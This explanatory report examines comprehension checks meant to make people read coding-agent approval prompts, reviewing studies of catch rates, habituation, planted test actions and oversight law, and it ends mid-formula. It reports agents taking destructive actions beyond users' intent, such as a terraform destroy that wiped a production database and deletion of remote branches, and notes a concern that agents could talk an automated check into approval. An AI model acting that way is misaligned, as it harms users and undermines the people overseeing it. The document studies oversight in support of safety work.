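# Comprehension checks as a defense against superficial human approval of AI agent actions

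## What approving an agent's action involves and what a comprehension check adds

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer, editing files or sending messages. Many agents pause before some of these actions and show an approval prompt, a message that asks a person, the reviewer, to allow or refuse the action. The pause can stop a harmful action only if the reviewer has some idea of what the action will do, but people often give superficial approval, meaning they approve without any such idea. One proposed defense is a comprehension check, which requires the reviewer to answer a question about the action or explain it before the approval counts.

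Programmers see approval prompts constantly because coding agents do much of their work by running commands in a shell, a text interface to the computer. Much of the research on agent approvals is about programmers.

### One approval, start to finish

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a mode in which a person approves its actions. In this mode, a developer might ask it to fix a bug. The agent edits a file and then proposes to run the project's tests with the shell command `npm test`. Before anything runs, the software around the AI model checks the command against the developer's saved rules and a built-in list of read-only commands that run without a prompt. Neither covers `npm test`, so the agent pauses for the developer's approval.

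In Anthropic's documentation, the prompt shows a description ("Run the test suite"), the command, a note that the command requires approval, and a question asking whether to proceed. The person can refuse, approve this command, approve it along with later commands that begin the same way, or approve it and switch to "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews actions in their place. If the person approves, the command runs, and the agent receives the output and continues.

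Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also has an approval policy. It sets when the agent must ask for permission, for instance before it uses the network or leaves its sandbox, the closed-off area where it normally works.

### Why approval becomes superficial

The obvious reason for superficial approval is the number of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that each developer faces dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day and that users approve 97% of the prompts. Most of those approvals are probably correct. If a developer answered 200 prompts a day and met one dangerous command a month, approving everything unread would be the right decision more than 99.9% of the time. Under those conditions, people pay less attention to the prompts, which psychologists call habituation. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion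 even when it is wrong, also makes superficial approval more likely.

The prompts also arrive while the reviewer is doing something else. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 13 of whom had at least seven years of programming experience, and found that they rarely watched an agent while it worked. One described their own understanding of agent-written code as "very surface level". A reviewer who hasn't been watching has to work out what the agent has been doing when the prompt appears, and may not have the time. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They list time pressure, trust in the agent and the importance of the task among the factors that determine how closely people look.

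Reading an approval prompt closely may not help much, because the prompt leaves out so much. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the reviewer less information than any other design the paper compares. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. The agent also writes the description that appears above the command. Human reviewers still see that description, but Anthropic removed the agent's descriptions from the input to the automated check behind auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this was to keep the agent from talking the check into a bad decision.

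Sometimes the context people need is on the screen and they skip it. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time, although the log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside server. Players were racing a clock, and about a third of the commands were threats, so the figure is weak evidence about workplaces, but it does show that putting the information nearby isn't enough to ensure people use it.

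Refusing an action in Claude Code can take more effort than approving it. A bare no normally stops the agent's turn, so a reviewer who wants to refuse the action and keep the agent working has to open a comment field and type a reason. Approval requires no reason, and one approval option permanently stops similar prompts from appearing. Reviewers therefore already have an incentive to explain their decision in their own words, but only when they refuse. A comprehension check would shift some of that effort to approval.

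Careful people also approve actions superficially. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts, though a survey can't confirm that. Still, the finding weakens the case that awareness of the risk will make people read what they approve.

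### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue more broadly that superficial approval gets worse the longer people work with agents. They reason that someone has to supervise an agent while it runs, because nobody can test in advance every sequence of actions it might take. The supervisor is usually the user, who is also trying to get a job done and has to follow plans, commands and outputs that appear faster than anyone can read them. Supervision requires knowing the task, noticing what looks wrong and keeping track of what the agent has done. These abilities fade with disuse, and people use them less when they delegate work to an agent. Lisanne Bainbridge described the same "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as it handles more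 of the work.

If developers treat approvals as a sign of an agent's success, a tired person's approval counts the same as a considered one. Training could then favor confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept, leading to more superficial approvals.

The paper is a position paper, and its evidence is mixed. Much of it concerns chatbots, essay writing and older kinds of automation, and some comes from developers' blog and forum posts about boredom. The feedback loop is a conjecture. One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper responds that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen. This difference is a good reason to think agents are harder to supervise, but a weaker reason to think people won't improve with practice.

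Among their remedies, Mitchell and colleagues propose "strategic friction", which includes asking questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?", and requiring explicit verification before an agent takes a consequential step. Researchers call this kind of intervention a cognitive forcing function. A forcing question is asked before a decision to make the person think, and it need not have a right answer. Mitchell and colleagues did not test any of these remedies on reviewers. They also observe that breaks, job rotation and later audits keep working when the reviewer's judgment has slipped. A question at the moment of approval lacks that advantage because it depends on the same effort that has run short, so it helps only if having to answer restores that effort.

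Anthropic responded to superficial approval by removing most of the approval prompts. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new sessions on most plans, after a test in which human reviewers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. If automation keeps handling most actions and people review the high-stakes ones, a comprehension check would apply to fewer, more consequential approvals, where spending half a minute on a question is easier to justify.

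### Three forms of the check

A comprehension check can ask the reviewer to recognize what an action does, to explain it, or to predict its result. One command will serve for all three. Terraform is a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure (servers, databases, networks) and keeps a record, the state file, of everything it manages. The command `terraform destroy` deletes all the resources in that record, as HashiCorp's *Destroy infrastructure*, a tutorial from the company behind Terraform, sets out. An agent proposes to run it, and the reviewer has to answer one of these:

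- Recognition: "What will this command delete? (a) The resources the agent created today. (b) Every resource in the current state file. (c) Everything in the cloud account." The answer is (b).
- Explanation: "Say in your own words what this command will do."
- Prediction: "Which of your databases will still exist after this command has run?"

Recognition questions are easy to mark, but someone who guesses will be right one time in three. Explanations must be marked by a person or another AI system. If the action stays blocked until the marker finds the explanation adequate, the check is called an explanation gate. Prediction questions require a person or program to know the outcome in advance.

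A real loss shows how much the three can differ. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the developer Alexey Grigorev describes using Claude Code to set up a new website one evening in February 2026. He had changed laptops and left his Terraform state file behind, so Terraform found no record of existing infrastructure and began to create duplicates. He told the agent to delete the duplicates and, meanwhile, copied the old state file across in an archive. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the new state file with the old one, which listed his live systems. It then suggested `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to finish the job. That looked logical to him, so he let it run. The command deleted the automatic backups and the database behind his online courses, which held two and a half years of students' work. Amazon, which hosted the database, restored a hidden copy a day later.

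Grigorev teaches Terraform. He would surely have picked (b). Asked to explain, he might have written that the command removes whatever Terraform has created, in this case the duplicates, and a marker working from HashiCorp's tutorial would have had little reason to object. Only the question about his databases touches what he didn't know, which was that the state file had changed. (No check could have fired that night as things stood. He told Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview, that he was running the agent with permission prompts switched off.)

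A question about what a command does in general can miss the danger in what it will do here. The tutorial answers the general question, but the answer to a question asking the user to predict what the command will do here is in a file on one laptop. A program would have to read that file to mark the reply, and if it can do that, it could instead print "this will delete your production database" on the prompt and ask nothing. A prediction check is worth the trouble only if it works better than that warning.

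### Attention, comprehension and judgment

Reviewers can go wrong in three ways. They may not read what is in front of them (attention), read it without understanding what the action will do (comprehension), or understand the action but be wrong about whether it should happen (judgment). Most of the players who approved `npm run analyze` with the evidence just above it seem to have failed in attention, though some may have read the log and not understood it. Grigorev read the agent's proposal but misunderstood its effect.

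An example that Anthropic adapted from its internal log of agent misbehavior can illustrate a failure of judgment. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", a branch being a separate line of work on the same code. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match their names and issued a command to delete them. A reviewer could read that command carefully, explain that it removes every matching branch from the server, predict which ones will be gone, and approve it. But the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and a colleague may still need one of the branches on the server. The reviewer would pass the recognition, explanation and prediction questions and still make the wrong decision, because those questions test whether they understand the command, not whether it fits the user's request.

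Similarly, Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. Automated reviewers also get this distinction wrong. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its automated check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

An experiment on approval therefore has to measure understanding and decisions separately. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions to approve or deny an agent's action, using one of four displays. The experiment measured their comprehension separately. It varied what the prompt showed, but did not make approval depend on answering a comprehension question.

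Comprehension checks borrow from three older practices. Medical researchers use consent tests, which quiz people about a study to check whether they understand what they are agreeing to. Survey researchers use attention checks, which show whether respondents read the instructions. Wu and colleagues put two in their survey and threw out 27 of 583 submissions for failing them. Clinicians use teach-back, asking patients to restate information in their own words, then explaining again whatever they misunderstood. These practices test attention or comprehension. Judgment is harder to score in medicine, because two patients can understand a trial equally well and reasonably make opposite choices about joining it.

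Some decisions about agent actions have a right answer, and researchers can create such cases by planting an action that looks harmful but never runs, then seeing whether the reviewer rejects it. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that reviewers reject. A false block is the rejection or delay of a harmless action. Researchers have to count false blocks too, because a check could raise the catch rate merely by making approval so tedious that reviewers reject more of everything.

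It is unclear whether a comprehension check improves reviewers' decisions or only their answers to the check. Reviewers might learn more about an action and still approve it. They might also decide better for the first twenty prompts, but by the two hundredth answer the check as automatically as they once clicked yes.

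## How often reviewers catch a bad action when they are only asked to approve

A comprehension check is worth using only if reviewers who have to answer it catch more harmful actions than reviewers who see an ordinary approval prompt. Any test of a check therefore needs the catch rate with ordinary prompts as a baseline. The best available estimate, from a company with an interest in the result, is that reviewers catch about one harmful command in seven.

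### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about approvals. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, since only the text of the prompt had changed.

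Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6% (give or take about two percentage points for chance). Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode's automated check, an AI classifier. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two figures follow by subtraction:

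| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column matters most if people review only what a classifier lets through. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands in that column, about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so one or two tricky ones could explain much of the difference. Still, a comprehension check placed behind a classifier would have to work on dangers that people seem especially bad at noticing.

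Testers who saw the dangerous prompt early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more other prompts. Habituation could explain this difference, but each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the two groups were different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. A cleaner test would show each reviewer several dangerous prompts, some early and some late.

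### How far the result carries over to real work

The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them careless. Some may have understood the command and approved it anyway because nothing on the machine belonged to them. Anthropic recorded only the approval, so its data can't distinguish testers who didn't look from those who didn't understand or didn't care. A question about the command might make an inattentive tester look, but it would do little for one who understood the danger and didn't care.

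Other features of the study probably made the task easier than real work. The testers knew someone was evaluating them. The danger was visible in the command itself, whereas the command that deleted Grigorev's database was dangerous because of a file that had changed earlier. The planted command may also have looked out of place next to the agent's other work. It is unclear whether all these differences make 13.6% too high or too low overall, but it could easily be too high for dangers that don't show in the command.

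The sources also leave unclear who the testers were. Anthropic's article calls them "paid professional testers", but a chart caption reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) on *Simon Willison's Weblog* calls them "paid developers". People paid to test software may care more about finishing the session than about the state of the computer.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which supports the decision it announced with the study to replace human approval with its own classifier. That interest casts more doubt on the classifier's 89% than on the testers' 13.6%. A classifier designed to block destructive commands should do well on clearly dangerous ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, used deliberately ambiguous tests and found that the classifier missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported. The human figure depends mainly on whether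 the commands really were clearly dangerous, which outsiders can't check because Anthropic hasn't listed them. Willison, who is sceptical of some of Anthropic's other security claims, finds it easy to believe that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the same testers refused harmless prompts, though that number would be easy to supply. Claude Code users in general refuse 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused at the same rate regardless of what the prompt contained, that would account for roughly 30 of the 143 refusals, and the 5% catch rate late in a session would be barely distinguishable from their ordinary refusal rate.

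### What approval rates reveal about developers at work

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because agents mostly ask to do safe things. Someone who refused 3% of prompts at random would have the same approval rate.

The company's stronger argument is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they evidently can say no. But a plan leaves more room for disagreement about taste than a command like `npm test`. A developer may reject a safe plan because it is overcomplicated or uses the wrong library. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that such objections are common: 65% of developers said they step in because an agent has misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, but only 34% because it was about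 to run a risky or destructive command. Rejecting a plan for any of these reasons requires reading it, so the 39% figure is decent evidence that people read plans, but poor evidence that they would notice a danger in one.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, has to distinguish decisions that a person makes with an AI system's help from decisions that the system makes alone. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted organisations to flag cases where reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The law may then treat the decisions as solely automated. Routine agreement alone does not meet this test, but a reviewer who only clicks to approve leaves no evidence of an assessment. A comprehension check would leave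 some, although a reviewer can answer a question correctly without weighing the decision.

Users' settings are better evidence of their attitude to prompts than the approval rate is. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Most of these rules cover an entire programming language, so any Python program, for instance, can run without a prompt. About 62% of users had switched prompts off at some point or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. A comprehension check attached to a prompt has no effect in those sessions. If the check makes prompts more tiresome, more people may switch them off, and a trial that forces everyone to keep prompts on would not detect this effect.

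Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions. It had an AI model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. Harmful actions counted as serious if they were at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, and people doing risky work may prefer to approve by hand, so the comparison can't show that manual approval causes more harm. But serious harmful actions did happen in sessions where a person was supposed to prevent them.

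Developers' own accounts support this. Of the 203 developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for access to the internet or outside services (36%). Developers who work on systems where failure could cause physical harm reported more approval without close review than others did for six of the seven types.

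Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These answers are self-reported, though, and developers who know of problems may simply be more honest about their habits. Developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed in the code, less often approved four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

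### Why players who expect threats do better

The catch rate was much higher in the browser game that scalex.dev reports on. Over more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player caught about two-thirds of threats. Players caught 88% of blatantly destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the computer. This 88% is the fairest comparison with Anthropic's 13.6%, since Anthropic also used clearly dangerous commands. The commands and the people differed, but a gap that large is hard to explain by knowledge alone. Many of Anthropic's testers could probably have recognised a dangerous command if someone had asked them to look for one.

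The game asked players to look for bad commands. It warned them about threats, and threats came up so often that a player who had just approved a few harmless commands had good reason to expect a bad one soon. Players also had nothing to do but judge commands, whereas each prompt interrupts a developer's other work.

Expecting threats also makes people more likely to refuse commands, but not necessarily better at telling safe ones from harmful ones. Someone who refuses everything catches every threat. In the game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which clears out old build files, 45% of the time, and a command that frees up a network port 43% of the time. At work, where nearly every prompt is safe, a reviewer with those habits would often block legitimate work. A comprehension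 check therefore couldn't be expected to match the game's catch rate without blocking too many safe commands.

Players most often missed `npm run analyze`, one of three `npm run` commands that hid their payload in a script. They missed these three 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that send data out or run hostile code, so a familiar name roughly doubled the miss rate. Players also disagreed about `cat ~/.zshrc`, which displays a settings file; 45.9% approved it. The file is harmless on some computers and contains passwords on others, so, as with `terraform destroy`, a reviewer can't decide whether to allow the command just by knowing what it does in general.

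Players missed more threats towards the end, even in a game this short. Its author, Alex Wauters, notes that this may be because players hurry to fit in a few more commands before time runs out.

### When reviewers have time to look

Three research groups have studied how people oversee agents without frequent interruptions. Participants mostly judged an agent's finished or recorded work rather than a command about to run, so the results don't directly estimate how often reviewers catch a bad action when asked to approve it. But they do show what goes wrong when people make an effort.

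Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python a coding agent and six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed an automatic check, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the other two it passed the check but contained a silent defect. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance. The researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

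Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. They did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71, so laziness doesn't explain the failures. In 23 attempts the checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work. In 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of the 35 they didn't see what the evidence meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. The remaining 26 led to fixes, and the other two fixes came by less direct routes. Participants most often failed at working out what might be wrong with the particular piece of code.

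A comprehension check that asks "What does this code do?" invites generic checking. Asking "What happens to the balance after a refund?" would have led reviewers to the defect, but whoever writes that question must already suspect refunds. Asking reviewers how sure they were would not have flagged most of the misses, because they chose 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 misses that had a confidence rating.

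The study also offers weak evidence that people are more attentive only briefly after seeing an agent fail. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people supplied those 11 attempts, so the size of the drop means little, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. If it holds up, a forcing question that works by startling people may lose its effect after a single uneventful approval. After the researchers showed participants their results halfway through, the share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may account for part of the increase.

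Giving reviewers clearer information seems like an alternative to asking them questions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser. In the first study, participants asked it to compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

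The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants were worst at spotting wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps (39% caught) and best when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions (65%), although the tasks also differed between the summary types. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A reviewer who can accurately retell what the agent did may be making the same mistake, and an explanation gate that accepts an accurate retelling would let them approve the action.

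For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a full interface and tested it against the existing one. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new design and 73% with the old, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer correct ones. They found errors faster with the new design, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new design than with the old (4.8 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale). The green check marks beside the requirements may explain this, because they were based on the agent's own account of what it had done, including its errors.

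The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a modest improvement in the catch rate. It still shows that reviewers can feel better informed without making better decisions. A comprehension check could have the same effect on reviewers if passing it reassures them.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found nearly the reverse, with better outcomes despite less awareness. They studied websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes or terms hidden in small print. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, doing eight others. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted as disagreement.

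People avoided most kinds of manipulation at least as often when they supervised the agent as when they worked alone. With boxes ticked in advance, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. The paper's text lists 14 of 16 tasks as improved, but its tabulated results show that 10 improved, 4 stayed the same and 2 got worse. But participants said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. They tended to watch only the item or tab the agent had chosen.

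People supervising Operator noticed less than people working alone but still did better. Tang and colleagues found that participants often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which protected them from tricks they hadn't spotted. Operator itself may also explain part of the result, since the researchers picked it because it avoided the most manipulation in earlier tests. Either way, better decisions did not come with better understanding. Someone who stops the agent whenever it looks odd can do well without being able to explain what was wrong, but would score badly on a comprehension check.

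### Testing reviewers with planted actions

Most real approvals can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because harmful actions are rare and nobody knows how many went unnoticed. Planted actions, such as Anthropic's swapped prompt, avoid this problem. *Looks Fine to Me* applies the same idea to code, using silent defects.

Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years. Software known as threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, a knife or a bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. The screener finds out immediately whether they caught it, and supervisors get a running record of each screener's performance. Screeners also see threats more often because of the planted images, which should help, since people searching for something very rare tend to miss it.

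Approval prompts suit the method well because the software can show a planted command and reveal the test as soon as the reviewer answers. An organisation could test a comprehension check by planting the same actions for reviewers with and without it. The organisation would need to count false blocks in both groups and continue well past 50 prompts, where Anthropic's testers did worst.

Planted actions test reviewers only on the kinds of danger someone thought to plant, and a clearly dangerous command is far easier to plant than a swapped file that makes an ordinary command dangerous. Reviewers may also start to assume that anything alarming is a test, and so think it is safe to approve. An organisation needs between 45 and 100 planted actions to estimate one reviewer's catch rate to within ten percentage points, depending on the rate, though it can measure a whole team much sooner.

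At least one regulator suggests something similar. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance for organisations that use AI in decisions about people, includes "mystery shopping exercises" that give reviewers deliberately misleading information to make sure their input is meaningful. The wording is odd, since the misleading information is meant to appear "if the human disagrees with the AI", and the advice doesn't cover how often to test or what result is good enough. The ICO also lists the exercises as an option to consider, separately from its ways to meet expectations. The latter include logging when and why reviewers override the system and giving reviewers a manageable caseload.

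The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and the ICO plans to draw on it for a statutory code of practice on AI. These rules concern significant decisions about people, such as whether to give someone a loan, so they don't normally apply to a developer approving a shell command.

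### Article 14 and the choice between a checklist and an experiment

The European Union's AI Act raises the same problem of proof. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

These duties don't apply yet, because an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the original date of 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. An agent that screens job applicants would probably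 fall under Article 14, but one that fixes a developer's code usually would not.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether a company complies. An auditor could use a checklist to see whether reviewers have been told about automation bias, whether they have had training, and whether there is a stop button. Or the company could run an experiment in which reviewers monitor the system for a set time, and researchers record whether the reviewers detect bad outputs and correctly override them.

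The checklist takes few resources, but a company can complete it even if its reviewers catch nothing. The item on automation bias is a particular concern, because in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew about incidents with agents were, if anything, less careful with approvals. An experiment measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it needs people trained in research methods, its results may not apply to another workplace, and the company may have to repeat it whenever the system or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist is inconclusive.

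Recording that reviewers passed a comprehension check would add something to a checklist, because it shows that they knew a fact about the action in front of them. It wouldn't show that they reject harmful actions. Planting harmful actions among the ones they review would test that, and it makes the experiment much easier to run when harm is easy to define, as with a command that deletes a customer database. Planted actions are less useful for testing reviewers of a hiring system that may be treating applicants unfairly. Langer and colleagues point out that definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once, so the people designing the test might not agree on which decisions a good reviewer should reject.

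## A simple model of how a question could change the decision

A comprehension check can raise the catch rate in two ways. It can get reviewers to read an action they would otherwise have approved without reading, so that more of them understand it when they decide (the teaching effect). It can also block the action when reviewers still don't understand it and fail the check (the screening effect). Suppose an agent proposes a command that would delete a customer database, and reviewers must say which databases will still exist afterwards. One reviewer looks up the answer, sees the problem and refuses. Another guesses wrong, so the software holds the command even though the check hasn't improved that reviewer's decision.

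Screening holds up a reviewer who guesses wrong, whether the command is harmful or harmless. Teaching should help reviewers tell the two apart, so a question's value depends largely on whether it teaches them anything in the few seconds before they decide.

### Evidence that answering questions teaches people

People remember material better after trying to recall it than after rereading it, which psychologists call the testing effect. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), 120 students read two short passages, then reread one and wrote down what they could remember of the other. Those tested a week later recalled 56% of the passage they had practised recalling and 42% of the one they had reread.

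But a reviewer decides within moments of answering, and rereading worked better over short delays. Students who took the final test after five minutes recalled 81% of the passage they had reread and 75% of the one they had practiced recalling. A second experiment, with 180 students, compared reading a passage four times with reading it once and recalling it three times. The rereaders remembered more after five minutes (83% to 71%) but less after a week (40% to 61%). The testing effect is therefore a poor reason to expect a question to improve the decision about the action on the screen. It might help with later actions, if a developer who has once worked out what `terraform destroy` deletes still remembers next month. A question could also help a reviewer who would otherwise have read nothing, but only by getting them to read.

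Later research supports the effect on memory. The 2025 review *The Use of Retrieval Practice in the Health Professions* cites meta-analyses that put the effect at about 0.5 standard deviations, or 0.4 when people have to apply what they learned to something new.

The testing effect seems to depend on effort, though. *Testing the testing effect on prolific* (Sigayret, Parmentier and Silvestre, 2026) found no significant effect in either of two experiments with paid online participants. In the second, 129 adults watched a video about lightning, then either wrote down what they remembered or watched it again. Two days later, the writers recalled an average of 7.4 of 19 ideas and the others recalled 6.5, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers suspect that participants weren't very engaged, even though many of the least diligent recruits had already been dropped. Only 240 of 426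 recruits spent the required three minutes on a preliminary writing task. A reviewer who wants to get back to work may put in no more effort than someone finishing a paid survey.

The evidence is stronger for asking for an explanation. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994), 14 eighth-grade pupils explained each of 101 sentences about the circulation of the blood, while ten others read the text twice. The explainers' test scores rose by 32 percentage points and the rereaders' by 22. The pupils could look back at the text during the final test, as a reviewer can look at the command, so the result isn't only about memory. But the explainers spent an average of 2 hours 5 minutes on the text and the rereaders 1 hour 6 minutes, and the extra time may account for some of the gain.

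Chi and colleagues counted a pupil's statement as an explanation only if it added something the text left out, so a paraphrase didn't count. After reading that the septum divides the heart into two sides, one pupil said that this keeps the blood from getting mixed up. All the pupils who made many such inferences ended up with a correct picture of the circulation, while many of the others did not. Those pupils might have learned more anyway, but the distinction is useful for designing an explanation gate. A marker who accepts "This command runs the analyze script" is rewarding paraphrase, which did less for the pupils than inference.

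Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a short review for teachers, presents the results of a meta-analysis of this research by type of prompt. Open questions improved learning by 0.56 standard deviations across 36 studies. Multiple-choice prompts improved it by 0.24, but only two studies used them and the result wasn't statistically significant. The largest effect, 1.37, came from prompts that asked learners to anticipate something, but it rests on a single study, so it offers only limited support for prediction questions. The benefit can also appear quickly. *Can prompts improve self-explaining an online video lecture?* (2023) reports that better explanations have been associated with better results on both immediate and delayed tests.

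Most of these learners were at school or university. *Effective Scaffolding Through Prompts in Digital Learning*, from the Technical University of Munich, summarises a meta-analysis of 68 experiments on hints, questions and feedback in digital courses. The average effect was 0.39 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. For working adults it was only 0.07. Many of the prompts were very different from a comprehension check, but reviewers are mostly working adults, so this is a reason to expect less from teaching than the classroom results suggest.

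Trying to explain something can also show people that they don't understand it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024) describes the original experiment on this by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

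*It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again for devices, in three studies with a total of 607 people. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026), a review, suggests that easy access to answers from AI may strengthen the illusion, because people feel they already know things they could look up.

A reviewer's loss of confidence is useful only if it changes what they do next. They might read the script and come to understand the action. They might refuse because they feel unsure, which stops harmful and harmless actions alike. Or they might approve anyway. The experiments measured ratings, so we can't tell from them which of these responses is most common.

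### The model

Let *r* be the chance that a reviewer understands the action after seeing an ordinary approval prompt. Let *d* be the chance of rejecting a harmful action with understanding, and *b* the chance of rejecting it without. The catch rate is then

**C = r·d + (1 − r)·b**

The value of *d* can be well below 1 because people can understand an action and still misjudge it. For example, a reviewer may know exactly which branches a command will delete but not know that a colleague needs one of them. The variable *b* covers refusals that come from general caution or luck.

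A check changes *r* to a new value, *r′*. Let *g* be the chance that someone who doesn't understand the action passes anyway, by guessing or in some other way. Those who fail can't approve the action, and those who pass make the same decision they would have made without the check. The new catch rate is

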